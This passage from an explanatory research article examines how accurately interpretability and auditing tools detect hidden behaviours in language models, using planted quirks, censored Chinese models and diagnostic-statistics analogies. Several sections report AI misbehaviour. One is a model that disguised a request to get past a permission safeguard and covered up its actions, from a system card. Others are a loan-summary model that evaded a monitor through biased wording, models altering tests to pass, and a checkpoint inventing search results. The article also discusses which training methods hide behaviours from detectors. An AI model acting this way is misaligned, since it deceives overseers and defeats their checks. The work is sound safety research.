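The 91% overstates the detection rate because, for the false-fact models, which made up most of the set, an answer earned grade 2 by naming the topic. An agent that said "cake baking" would have passed without noticing that the facts about baking were false. A higher grade for these models required naming specific false facts, so the 30% is closer to the rate at which agents found the behaviour.

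Minder and colleagues also tested whether other training would make the trace harder to detect. For five false facts in each of two models, they compared the test model with a version from before its chat training, so the difference included that training too. The agent did about as well as before. But the narrow training still came last, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trace would survive months of broad training afterward.

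Broad chat training alone left little or no trace, and fine-tuning on a somewhat wider subject left a partial one. A detector that relies on the trace would therefore have little evidence of a problem that arose during broad training.

### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, meaning the model has learned something useful only for its training data. If every training document is about cake, the model can predict all of them slightly better by always raising the probability of words about cake.

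They tested this by removing the trace and measuring how well the model then predicted text. Let d be the average difference, and let h be the activations at some point in a text. They replaced the test model's activations with

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_test, where P = d dᵀ ÷ ‖d‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies along d. The test model therefore takes that part from the original and keeps the rest of its own activation. If the explanation is right, this change should make the model worse at predicting its training documents and better at predicting ordinary text.

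Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model. In a Gemma model, prediction of the training documents got much worse, as expected, but prediction of ordinary text also got slightly worse. Replacing the activations along other directions harmed that model about as much. The researchers think fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that any such replacement disrupted it.

Overfitting also suggests mixing in unrelated data as a remedy, so that the training documents no longer all share a subject. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 passages of ordinary web text. Adding only 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent's average grade was above 2.

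In the Llama model, the remedy made the trace disappear with the first 4,000 passages, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The other two models showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Some of the drop in detection may therefore have come from weaker beliefs, which would be harder for any detector to detect.

Mixing may also hide the trace from one detector but not another. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the two models' scores for possible next words instead of their internal activations. The method found more words related to the training data than Minder's did at every mixture tested, up to two unrelated samples for each relevant one, and an agent that used it also did better. A developer who finds no trace with one method can't conclude that a test model has none.

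### Matching how often the behaviour appears

To separate a behaviour from by-products of how it was planted, researchers need test models that show the behaviour equally often but learned it in different ways. AuditBench didn't control for this, but Szablewski and colleagues did. They planted three quirks in 61 small models, most of them versions of OLMo 2 1B or Gemma 3 1B that differed in how they had learned the quirk. The quirks were preferring Italian dishes, bringing up submarines and holding false beliefs about baking cakes.

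The team adjusted the amount of training data and the size of each training step until all versions of a quirk had similar expression rates. On new prompts, nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the reference version, though the document-trained cake models based on OLMo were slightly further below it. In replies where the quirk shouldn't appear, it appeared 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1%. A language model that was shown ordinary replies but wasn't told what to look for could rarely guess the quirk, so a white-box method that succeeded was probably not just benefiting from obvious behaviour.

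The team used seven planting methods. Six of them applied document training, transcript training or direct preference optimisation (DPO) to a finished model, each with and without unrelated data. In DPO, a model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better.

The seventh method, integrated training, alters the data in one of the model's original training stages. This was possible because OLMo's developers had published its data and its whole training process. Szablewski's team changed some of the preference data to favour the quirk, then repeated the DPO stage. For Italian food they rewrote existing replies, for submarines they added pairs from other datasets, and for cakes they generated new pairs. The model learned the quirk alongside everything else it normally learns in that stage, much as it might have if the original data had happened to favour Italian food.

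Even with matched expression rates, detection varied widely between planting methods. Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for every quirk and both base models when the team used steering or activation oracles. The logit lens was an exception for the Italian-food quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The teachers were models with planted quirks, and the students were clean models trained on the teachers' replies. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because traits can pass between models with the same base through data that seems unrelated. For example, the cat-loving model in Minder's set picked up its preference from lists of numbers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students and left out one that was incoherent.

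| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Learning from a transcript-trained teacher | 28.9% |
| Learning from a document-trained teacher | 21.7% |
| Learning from a DPO-trained teacher | 5.6% |
| Learning from any trained teacher | 16.3% |

On average, activation oracles were about two and a half times as successful on directly trained models as on students that showed the quirk about equally often. Their success rate was 5 to 55 percentage points lower on the students, depending on the quirk and the base model.

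Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data is unnatural in style, and that this makes the resulting models easy to interpret. A student is trained only on its teacher's replies, where the quirk appears within the teacher's ordinary way of writing. This explanation is plausible, though the team didn't test it separately.

The students also learned from example conversations, so in a sense they too had transcript training. A report that names only the planting method therefore leaves out an important fact, the source of the transcripts. The data source also mattered in another experiment, where the quirk was generally harder to find after the team replaced the submarine data with synthetic data and kept the training method and expression rate the same.

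### A disagreement about mixing in unrelated data

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. In Szablewski's models, mixing relevant and unrelated data in equal amounts had no consistent effect on detection. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing substantially lowered detection in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

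The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different detectors. Minder's team relied on decoding and steering. When Szablewski's team used the logit lens, many results were too weak to distinguish from noise, but the rest tended to show lower detection with mixing. Their steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion. The clearest disagreement therefore comes from activation oracles, which Minder's team didn't test.

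Differences in expression rates may explain some of the remaining gap. Szablewski's team trained the mixed models until they showed the quirk as often as the unmixed ones, whereas mixing weakened the false beliefs in at least some of Minder's models. If so, some of the benefit that Minder's team credited to more realistic training came from weakening the behaviour.

Mixing can also introduce a new by-product. Wang and colleagues added general chat data to the training of their medical models, which made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one set of chat data, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Minder's trace was already almost absent from these medical models, so mixing had little to remove. A developer should probably check for a trace before adding data to remove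 it.

### What the matched comparison can't settle

Szablewski's results are good evidence that the planting method matters, but they don't give a detection rate for natural problems. Both base models have about a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and all three quirks are harmless. Integrated training changed only one late stage. The team expects a quirk from an earlier stage to be even harder to detect, but hasn't tried it.

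They also matched expression rates within each quirk but didn't vary them, so we can't tell how much detection would fall if a behaviour became rarer. Quirks with higher expression rates tended to be easier to find, but the quirks also differed in other ways.

Chance is a less serious concern. The team trained the cake models on the same data in three orders, and the scores varied much less than they did between planting methods. But the cake quirk was hard to find in most versions, so the scores had little room to vary. Changing the base model had more effect than changing the data order, and it sometimes changed which planting method made quirks easiest to find.

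Detectors generally did better when they could compare a test model with its original, and this comparison may explain some of the differences between planting methods. Activation oracles' success on the Italian-food quirk depended heavily on the planting method when they were given the difference between the two models, but they did about equally well on every version when given only the test model's activations. This suggests that, at least for this quirk, the planting method mainly affected what the comparison could reveal.

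### Leaked documents and damaged models

A test model's ordinary output can also reveal its hidden behaviour. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 pieces of text from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models without telling them to play PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in their training documents. Of these texts, 15.2% still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 texts that did, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact.

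An auditor who reads such a passage has found the training documents. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's note, independent researchers describe a tool that looks for this kind of leak. It has the test model complete many pieces of text, then picks out the completions that are much more likely under the test model than under a reference model. They report an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, higher than any other tool's, and nearly perfect results on the document-trained models. They also warn that a model that became deceptive on its own wouldn't leak this way, so their results could mislead people about how well the tool works.

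Leaks make behaviours easier to find, but planting can damage a model in ways that make them harder to find. Most of the test models Arcadia Alignment examined had less consistent preferences than the original models and were worse at following instructions, even when they still did well on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. One Qwen model from AuditBench formatted its private reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

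Some of these findings are open to dispute. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had deliberately trained those models without private reasoning, and that their main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic would naturally be worse at following precise instructions. That seems a fair objection to calling every such change damage, but it doesn't explain the leaks.

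*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) applied the same tests after each stage of planting a behaviour. Document training and supervised fine-tuning made the model's preferences less consistent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, did little further harm. The overall decline was much smaller than in earlier test models, so planting a behaviour needn't damage a model as badly as it often has.

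### When more natural models are easier to read

Wang and colleagues used their recommended comparisons to study how damage relates to detection. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model scores replies. To check whether a test model's reasoning looked natural, they gave a language model judge solutions to maths problems from both the test model and its original, and asked which model had written each one. They treated the reasoning as fully natural if the judge did no better than chance. For activations, they counted how many of the words that Minder's method decoded were related to the planted behaviour.

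They examined 19 of Szablewski's models and found that the logit lens worked better on those closer to the original. Its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores, 0.61 with conversation quality and 0.58 with the naturalness of the reasoning. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.) Two cake models each showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one was the self-repeating model mentioned earlier. The logit lens found relevant words more often in the other, which could still hold a conversation.

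We would expect the opposite if planting only made behaviours easier to find. A trial on damaged models can therefore underestimate how often a detector would succeed on healthy ones.

The result applies to the logit lens, and other detectors may behave differently. DPO generally preserved more of the models' capabilities than supervised fine-tuning in Wang's measurements, yet activation oracles had some of their worst results on models trained with integrated DPO. With only 19 models and three quirks, some of the correlation could come from differences between the quirks or the training methods. Wang and colleagues say they have not shown that damage is the cause.

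Results were mixed for their medical models, which they read with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. Among models biased by a patient's sex, those that conversed better revealed less about the bias (a correlation of −0.40). Among models biased by race, those with more accurate medical answers revealed more (0.49). The two correlations use different measures of quality, so they don't cleanly test whether the effect reverses, but they are a good reason not to assume it always has the same sign.

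### Separating white-box evidence from good questioning

A white-box method can also get credit for information that prompting alone would have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 720 test models. Each was a copy of Gemma 2 2B that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some were trained to explain the rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain it.

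An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, asking for the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box method. When the explanation was false or missing, tools that estimate how strongly each fact influenced the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

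Zhong and colleagues also found that the more successful tools' scores depended on which facts affected the decision, while most other tools' scores depended mainly on which facts appeared in the input and what their values were, whether or not the rule used them. A tool's output can therefore look relevant to a task but contain almost no information about the behaviour.

They argue that poor results on such simple models are informative, because a method that fails on them is unlikely to work in a harder, real audit. Kohn and colleagues used the same reasoning to accept a poor result from a study of easy cases. The argument holds only if the test models are easy cases.

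Wang and colleagues raise doubts about that. They tested 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation, and a judge could tell their reasoning from the original model's roughly 77% of the time, going by the published score. The models had also become worse at conversation. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and said nothing when asked why, so they gave an auditor less information than most ordinary models would.

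Wang's team trained new versions with DPO, using the same hidden rules, and these were closer to the original on all these measures. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and conversation had improved most. Changes in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. Some of Pando's poor results for the logit lens may therefore have come from how the models were trained.

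### Merging a test model with its original

Wang and colleagues propose a cheap way to repair such damage, called model merging. It takes a weighted average of the test model's parameters and the original's:

W_merged = (1 − q) W_original + q W_test

Setting q = 1 gives the test model, and q = 0 gives the original. They look for a value in between that keeps the planted behaviour and recovers most of the lost capability.

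In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was as frequent at q = 0.8 as in the unmerged model, and fell below the researchers' minimum only at q = 0.6 or lower. As the merged model moved closer to the original, its medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original's, and its reasoning became indistinguishable from the original's. For all three biases, merged models had the best overall scores for capability and naturalness.

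However, merging doesn't imitate how a natural problem would arise. It scales down every parameter change from planting by the same proportion, so a by-product that is strong relative to the behaviour may remain strong. Merging seems more useful for repairing damage than for removing a trace.

### Checks to run before trusting a detection rate

Anyone who measures a detection rate on planted behaviours can look for these problems directly.

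| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Train control models on the same subject, in the same style and by the same amount, without the behaviour | Whether the detector responds to the subject or to the behaviour |
| Give a black-box agent the same replies and the same number of prompts | How much the white-box method adds to ordinary questioning |
| Plant the behaviour in several ways at matched expression rates, including integrated training or distillation | How much the detection rate depends on the planting method |
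| Search ordinary output for material from the training data | Whether an auditor could succeed by finding the training documents |
| Compare the test model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning with the original's | Whether damage might be hiding the behaviour or giving it away |
| Repeat the inspection without the original model, or with a much earlier version | Whether the detector needs a comparison that auditors may not have |
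| Repeat the training with another base model and another ordering of the data | Whether the result depends on one model or on chance |

The first of these checks can overturn a good result. Suppose a detector reports "cake baking" for 85% of models that learned false facts about baking, and for 80% of models that learned accurate recipes from similar documents. The detector usually recognises the subject, but these results give very little evidence that it can recognise false beliefs.

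An evaluator could also adapt Minder's replacement experiment by removing the average difference from the test model's activations, then measuring the expression rate again and rerunning the detector. If the behaviour is as frequent as before but the detector no longer finds it, the detector was probably relying on the trace. If the behaviour disappears too, the result is ambiguous, because the behaviour and the trace may depend on the same part of the activations.

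Merging offers a similar test for damage. The evaluator would choose a value of q that leaves the expression rate unchanged and run the detector on the models before and after merging. If the detector does better after merging, damage was probably making the behaviour harder to detect. If it does worse, it may have been relying on signs of damage or on the size of the planted change, and the controls with harmless training can help show which.

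## Testing on problems nobody planted

Those checks can show that a detection rate depends on how researchers planted a behaviour, but not what the rate would have been if the behaviour had arisen naturally. The direct way to find out is to run the detector on models with problems nobody planted. Researchers must then use something other than the detector to establish which models have a problem.

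### How an investigation can hide the misses

Confirming that a model has a natural problem requires an expensive investigation, so a company will mostly investigate models that already look suspicious. Doctors similarly tend to order a biopsy only after a positive screening test, so a study that counts only the patients who had biopsies will leave out most of the cases the test missed. This error is called verification bias, and it arises whenever a test's result affects who gets the reference standard.

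Suppose 100 of the models a company has trained have some hidden fault, and a detector flags 60 of them. The company investigates every flagged model but only one in ten of the others, so it confirms all 60 detected faults and about 4 of the 40 missed ones:

apparent sensitivity = 60 ÷ (60 + 4) = 94%, when the true figure is 60%

If the company chose the unflagged models at random, it can correct the error by counting each confirmed miss ten times, but the correction is imprecise. The investigation could easily have found anywhere from 1 to 7 of the missed faults, which would put the corrected estimate anywhere from 86% down to 46%. Verification bias also makes specificity look too low, because most of the clean models that passed are never investigated and so never confirmed to be clean.

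Incorporation bias is a related error in which the test's own result is part of the evidence for the diagnosis. An auditing team might see a suspicious pattern in a model's activations, search until it finds some odd replies, and record the two together as a confirmed fault. If the team records faults only this way, the detector's sensitivity is 100% by definition.

Even a reference standard that never uses the detector can favour it if the two work alike. Problems in released models are probably found mostly when a user or tester notices something odd in the output. A new tool that reads output should therefore do well on them. Like the collections of real software bugs, a list of these problems also leaves out whatever nobody has found.

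### False answers from censored models

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied false answers that no safety researcher had planted. There are many cases, and the truth can be established without relying on a detector. Chinese developers train their openly available models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these subjects, the models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods, but occasionally answer correctly.

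Casademunt and colleagues ran their main tests on two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (the "8B model" below). A language model wrote 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 sensitive subjects. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers from 0 for misinformation to 100 for accuracy, with 50 for a refusal. The team kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many could come from one subject. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

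To establish the facts, they had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI, answer each question 20 times. They split its answers into separate factual claims and kept a claim only if it appeared in at least three answers and a model from Google judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 facts for the 90 questions. Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of these facts in 37% of its answers and the 8B model in 45%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 mini.

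A model could give a false answer because it had never learned the facts, so the team also needed evidence that these models had learned them. Over ten answers to each question, the 8B model normally gave 26% of the facts. After extra training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. That training couldn't have taught it those facts, so it must have learned many of them earlier.

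### How well the detectors did

The team then tried several ways of telling false answers from truthful ones. The simplest was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. In a variant, they asked the model in the same conversation whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

The white-box method was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The team trained it on 306 pairs of statements unrelated to the censored subjects. The two statements in each pair were identical, but one followed an instruction to be truthful and the other an instruction to be deceptive. For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini also judged the answers.

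In the table, the false answers are the cases with the problem, and balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Model that gave the answers | Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 93.9% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, judging the answer as another's | 80.9% | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model, asked directly | 77.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
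| Qwen3-32B | Probe | 85.7% | 57.0% | 71.3% |
| 8B model | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| 8B model | Same model, judging the answer as another's | 95.5% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| 8B model | Same model, asked directly | 20.5% | 48.4% | 34.4% |
| 8B model | Probe | 68.7% | 96.8% | 82.7% |

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that a censored model judges its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored one does. That is fair for Qwen3-32B, which came within six points of GPT-4.1 mini, but the 8B model was 13 points behind. They also say the probes are about as accurate as self-judgement, which is true only for the 8B model. On that model, though, the probe missed almost a third of the false answers but rarely flagged a truthful one, while self-judgement caught nearly all the false answers but flagged 29% of the truthful ones.

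The probe's false alarms on Qwen3-32B seem to come from setting its cut-off on clean examples that were too easy. The team chose the cut-off so that the probe would flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat replies, but it flagged 43% of truthful answers about censored subjects.

The results for the 8B model are less certain because it gave so few truthful answers. The published percentages fit a total of about 31 truthful answers, in which case the probe's 3.2% false-alarm rate represents one false alarm. On the ten questions used for tuning, the probes for both models were barely better than chance at ranking false answers above true ones, so their accuracy may vary considerably between small sets of questions.

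GPT-4.1 mini had an advantage as a judge because the facts came from its own answers, which is a form of incorporation bias. The check by Google's model should have limited this, but errors that both models share would still count in GPT-4.1 mini's favour. Its accuracy therefore probably slightly overestimates what an uncensored judge could achieve.

The team also left out ambiguous answers. An answer counted as truthful if it scored above 50 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none. It counted as false if it scored 50 or less and mentioned no more than half of the facts. Leaving out the rest makes the test easier for any detector, just as leaving out unclear ultrasound scans did in the studies of blood clots. Casademunt and colleagues repeated the analysis with every answer included and report no qualitative difference.

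Some techniques that had worked on planted behaviours failed on the censored models. Having a model write the user's next message had revealed hidden information in earlier audits, but here it lowered Qwen3-32B's average honesty score from 43 to 38. The model usually then wrote another censored reply. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped researchers uncover planted objectives, revealed little that was not already in the text.

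### A natural problem, but a selected one

Casademunt and colleagues chose which of these unplanted falsehoods to test. They took roughly the worst-scoring tenth of their candidate questions, and because a refusal scored 50, the scoring favoured questions that drew outright falsehoods. They say they preferred questions with a mixture of true and false answers to ones the model always refused. They expected that if the model always refused the questions, a technique that removes its tendency to refuse would dominate the results. The choice of questions could therefore have changed which technique came out best, much as the choice of planting method did in AuditBench.

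They also chose the models. They considered a version of Llama that was trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, but left it out because it gave false answers much less often than R1 did. That was sensible for a study that needed many false answers, but it also removed a milder case of the same problem, as medical researchers do when they recruit only patients with obvious disease.

Censorship is natural by the definition used here, since nobody created it as a test case, but it may also be unrepresentative of unintended faults. The developers wanted the behaviour and presumably trained for it, so the models may have seen many examples of the approved answers. An unintended fault might develop without any such examples. If deliberate training on a subject leaves a clearer trace in the activations, censorship could be easier to detect than a fault that developed by accident.

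I would still place it closer to a natural problem than to a typical test model, because the censorship is part of a product people use and the developers had no reason to make it convenient to study. The figures in the table are good evidence about detecting falsehoods a model has learned to tell on particular subjects, but much weaker evidence about a model that decides for itself when to mislead someone.

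### When is a false answer a deception?

Much work on deception aims to detect that kind of model, and Smith and colleagues explain why such detectors are so hard to test. They want a detector for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A false statement doesn't by itself show strategic deception, because the label depends on what the model believed and wanted.

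They compare the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Anthropic's sleeper agents likewise might be deceiving someone or might only have learned a reflex.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance that the scenario encourages, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

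A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini it was Qwen, it kept saying so under most questioning. A test that scored this as lying might be mislabeling a sincere mistake.

One example falls between planted and natural problems. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, and rewarded it when the final decisions favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The researchers had set up the biased reward and the monitor, but they hadn't trained the model on demonstrations of the fault. The narrow task may still make the fault unusually easy to find. The example also doesn't show whether the model was deceiving the monitor or had only picked up a habit of wording.

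Looking for deception in ordinary use doesn't solve the labelling problem. Smith and colleagues think real cases are often at least as hard to label as artificial ones, because they have more possible explanations. They also think it quite possible that current models don't deceive strategically in natural settings, in which case there would be no natural cases on which to measure a detector's sensitivity.

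Researchers can also count a case as deceptive when the model states its intention to deceive in its written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models but warn that it labels all unstated deception as honest. A detector could then score well by recognising talk of deception. The reference standard would confirm only the more obvious cases, as bacterial culture did for tuberculosis.

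Their most practical suggestion is to choose specific behaviours that current models do show, such as altering a test to pass it. To check whether a model altered a test, an evaluator doesn't first have to decide what the model intended. This would measure the detector's sensitivity to altered tests rather than to strategic deception, but the cases would be real.

### Explaining behaviour found in ordinary conversations

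Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that collects thousands of unplanned behaviours. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and samples 30 replies to each. A second language model searches the replies for anything unexpected, then investigates the cause by editing the prompt and counting how often the behaviour still appears.

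In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

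These experiments supply a reference standard that doesn't depend on any white-box tool. Karvonen and colleagues used it to test three such tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. In these tests, a version of Claude read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

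None of the tools improved the predictions on either of the two models tested. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and when another Claude model tuned the prompts and settings overnight. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

They suggest that the tools do better on planted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the activations. If a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min". The tools typically picked up both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link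 in only 0.6% of cases.

This tests explanation rather than detection, because Claude already knew which behaviour to explain. The test was also limited to behaviours whose causes an investigator could isolate by editing a prompt. The best score a tool could achieve without running the experiment itself is unknown, so there may have been little room for improvement. But as Karvonen and colleagues argue, failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for questions without them.

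### White-box findings in system cards

AI companies already apply these tools to natural problems and report some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes cover-ups by early versions of that model. In a related episode, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request.

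During these episodes, Anthropic's researchers found activity in features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. They took this to mean that the model was aware of its deception, even where its words left that unclear. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5, similarly reports that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user and appears aware that they are transgressive.

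These results are encouraging for white-box methods because nobody planted the behaviour. But the researchers were examining episodes they already knew about, so the results don't show that the features would have helped anyone find the problem. To estimate a detection rate, they would have to choose the features and a cut-off in advance, then count how often the features exceeded it in known cover-ups and in ordinary work. The count in ordinary work matters because a feature for concealment might also be active when a model is properly keeping a password private.

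Karvonen and colleagues point out that system cards tend to use these tools on questions where nothing else can check the answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. The tools would be most valuable for these questions, but a miss would leave no evidence. The researchers add that the cards present most such findings with caution.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked at four case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The natural language autoencoder pointed to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The fault was real and the diagnosis useful, but Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Claude could also do this for the other three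 cases.

The tool could still help an investigator choose between several plausible guesses, but the four successes are weak evidence that it finds what other methods would miss.

### A frozen, blind test on past models

A company could run a much stronger test with its own records. During training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and some of these will have faults that were discovered later. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 that invented a report of search results. The company could run a detector on such checkpoints as if it didn't yet know about the faults.

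The first step is to choose the cases by a written rule, such as every confirmed fault of a certain severity over two years. Like enrolling consecutive patients, this stops researchers from picking the faults that suit their method. The evidence for each fault should come from user reports, incident records or experiments on prompts, not from the detector or anything closely related to it.

Next, the researchers fix the prompts, the cut-offs, the version of any AI agent and the rule for grading its report before they see any test cases. They can tune all of these on other checkpoints beforehand, as Casademunt's team did with its ten spare questions. If they change the method after seeing the results, they need new test cases.

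The people running the detector also shouldn't know which checkpoints have faults, or what the faults are. Removing the names isn't enough if the detector uses a language model, because the model may have been trained on reports of a well-known incident. The company should either choose incidents that never became public or use a model whose training data ends before the incidents became public.

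Clean checkpoints can come from before the fault appeared in the same training run, or from after the developers fixed it. They share much of the faulty checkpoints' broad training, but they may have faults other than the known one. If the detector reports a different fault, someone should investigate it by another method before counting it as a false alarm.

The company should then publish the result for every case, including misses and inconclusive results, with enough detail for readers to place each fault in a stratum. Readers can't calculate a detection rate from the successes alone.

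Such a test would probably be small. If a company had eight suitable faults and the detector found six, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 97%. The test would also include only faults that somebody had found by other means, so it couldn't show how well the detector finds the best-hidden ones. But a miss would still be informative, because the detector would have failed to find a real fault that the company had needed to find.

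Most of the necessary checkpoints and incident records belong to the companies. Outside researchers can run similar tests on openly available models, but they need a problem they can verify themselves, which is why the censored models are so useful.

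## Calculating a detection rate for the problems that matter

Most evaluators will have only results on planted behaviours, not old checkpoints with known faults. They can still make those results more useful by splitting them into strata and weighting each stratum by its share of the target mix.

### Reweighting the coding example

Suppose the vendor in the coding example tested its detector on 100 models trained to fake passing tests, and the company has chosen a target mix of 10:30:60.

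| Stratum | Found in the trial | Share of the trial | Share of the target mix | Weight of each test model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and open | 63 of 70 (90%) | 70% | 10% | 0.14 |
| Occasional | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Rare and concealed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 10% | 60% | 6 |

The vendor can truthfully advertise a detection rate of 74%. For the company, the weighted sum is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30, so it should expect the detector to find 30% of the faults that reach its audit.

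The company should repeat the calculation for its other plausible mixes. A mix of 20:40:40 gives a detection rate of 42%, and 5:15:80 gives 20%. These rates differ widely, but both are far below 74%.

The new figure is also less precise than the old one, because it depends mostly on ten models. The detector found one of those ten, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even if the other two sensitivities were exactly right, the company's figure could be anywhere from 24% to 51%. If the vendor had trained its 100 models in the proportions 10:30:60, the standard error of the company's figure would have been about 3.7 percentage points instead of 6.6. Anyone who knows the target mix in advance should therefore make more of the test models hard cases.

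Medical statisticians use the same idea to estimate accuracy in one population from results in another. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, studied a formula that predicts from smoking history, age and other characteristics whether someone will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They had results from two large screening trials, but wanted to know the formula's accuracy for everyone in the United States who met one trial's entry criteria. A national survey included 219 such people but did not record who later developed cancer. The researchers gave more weight to trial participants who resembled the people in the survey.

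Reweighting raised sensitivity from 61% to about 84% and lowered specificity from 67% to about 41%. It can therefore raise a detection rate as well as lower it. The people in the survey were slightly older on average and had smoked for longer, so the formula probably put more of them above the cut-off, whether or not they went on to develop cancer. The area under the curve hardly changed (0.70 in the trials and 0.68 to 0.70 after reweighting), so an evaluator who checked only that figure would have missed the 23-point change in sensitivity.

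Readers can't reweight a single published number, so studies have to report the strata separately. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*. In their model, a tongue-swab test that detects the bacteria above a fixed level would find 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough, and 68% among people who had sought care for their symptoms. They want researchers to report accuracy by severity and bacterial load, in tables that combine several such features, and to release each patient's results so that others can reweight them.

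One blood test for inflammation, for example, detected 91% of tuberculosis cases with a high bacterial load and 47% of those with a low one. A clinic where 30% of cases have a high load can expect the test to detect about 60% of its cases. A table for an AI detector could similarly list detection rates by expression rate and by how well the model disguises the behaviour.

### When planted and natural cases differ within a stratum

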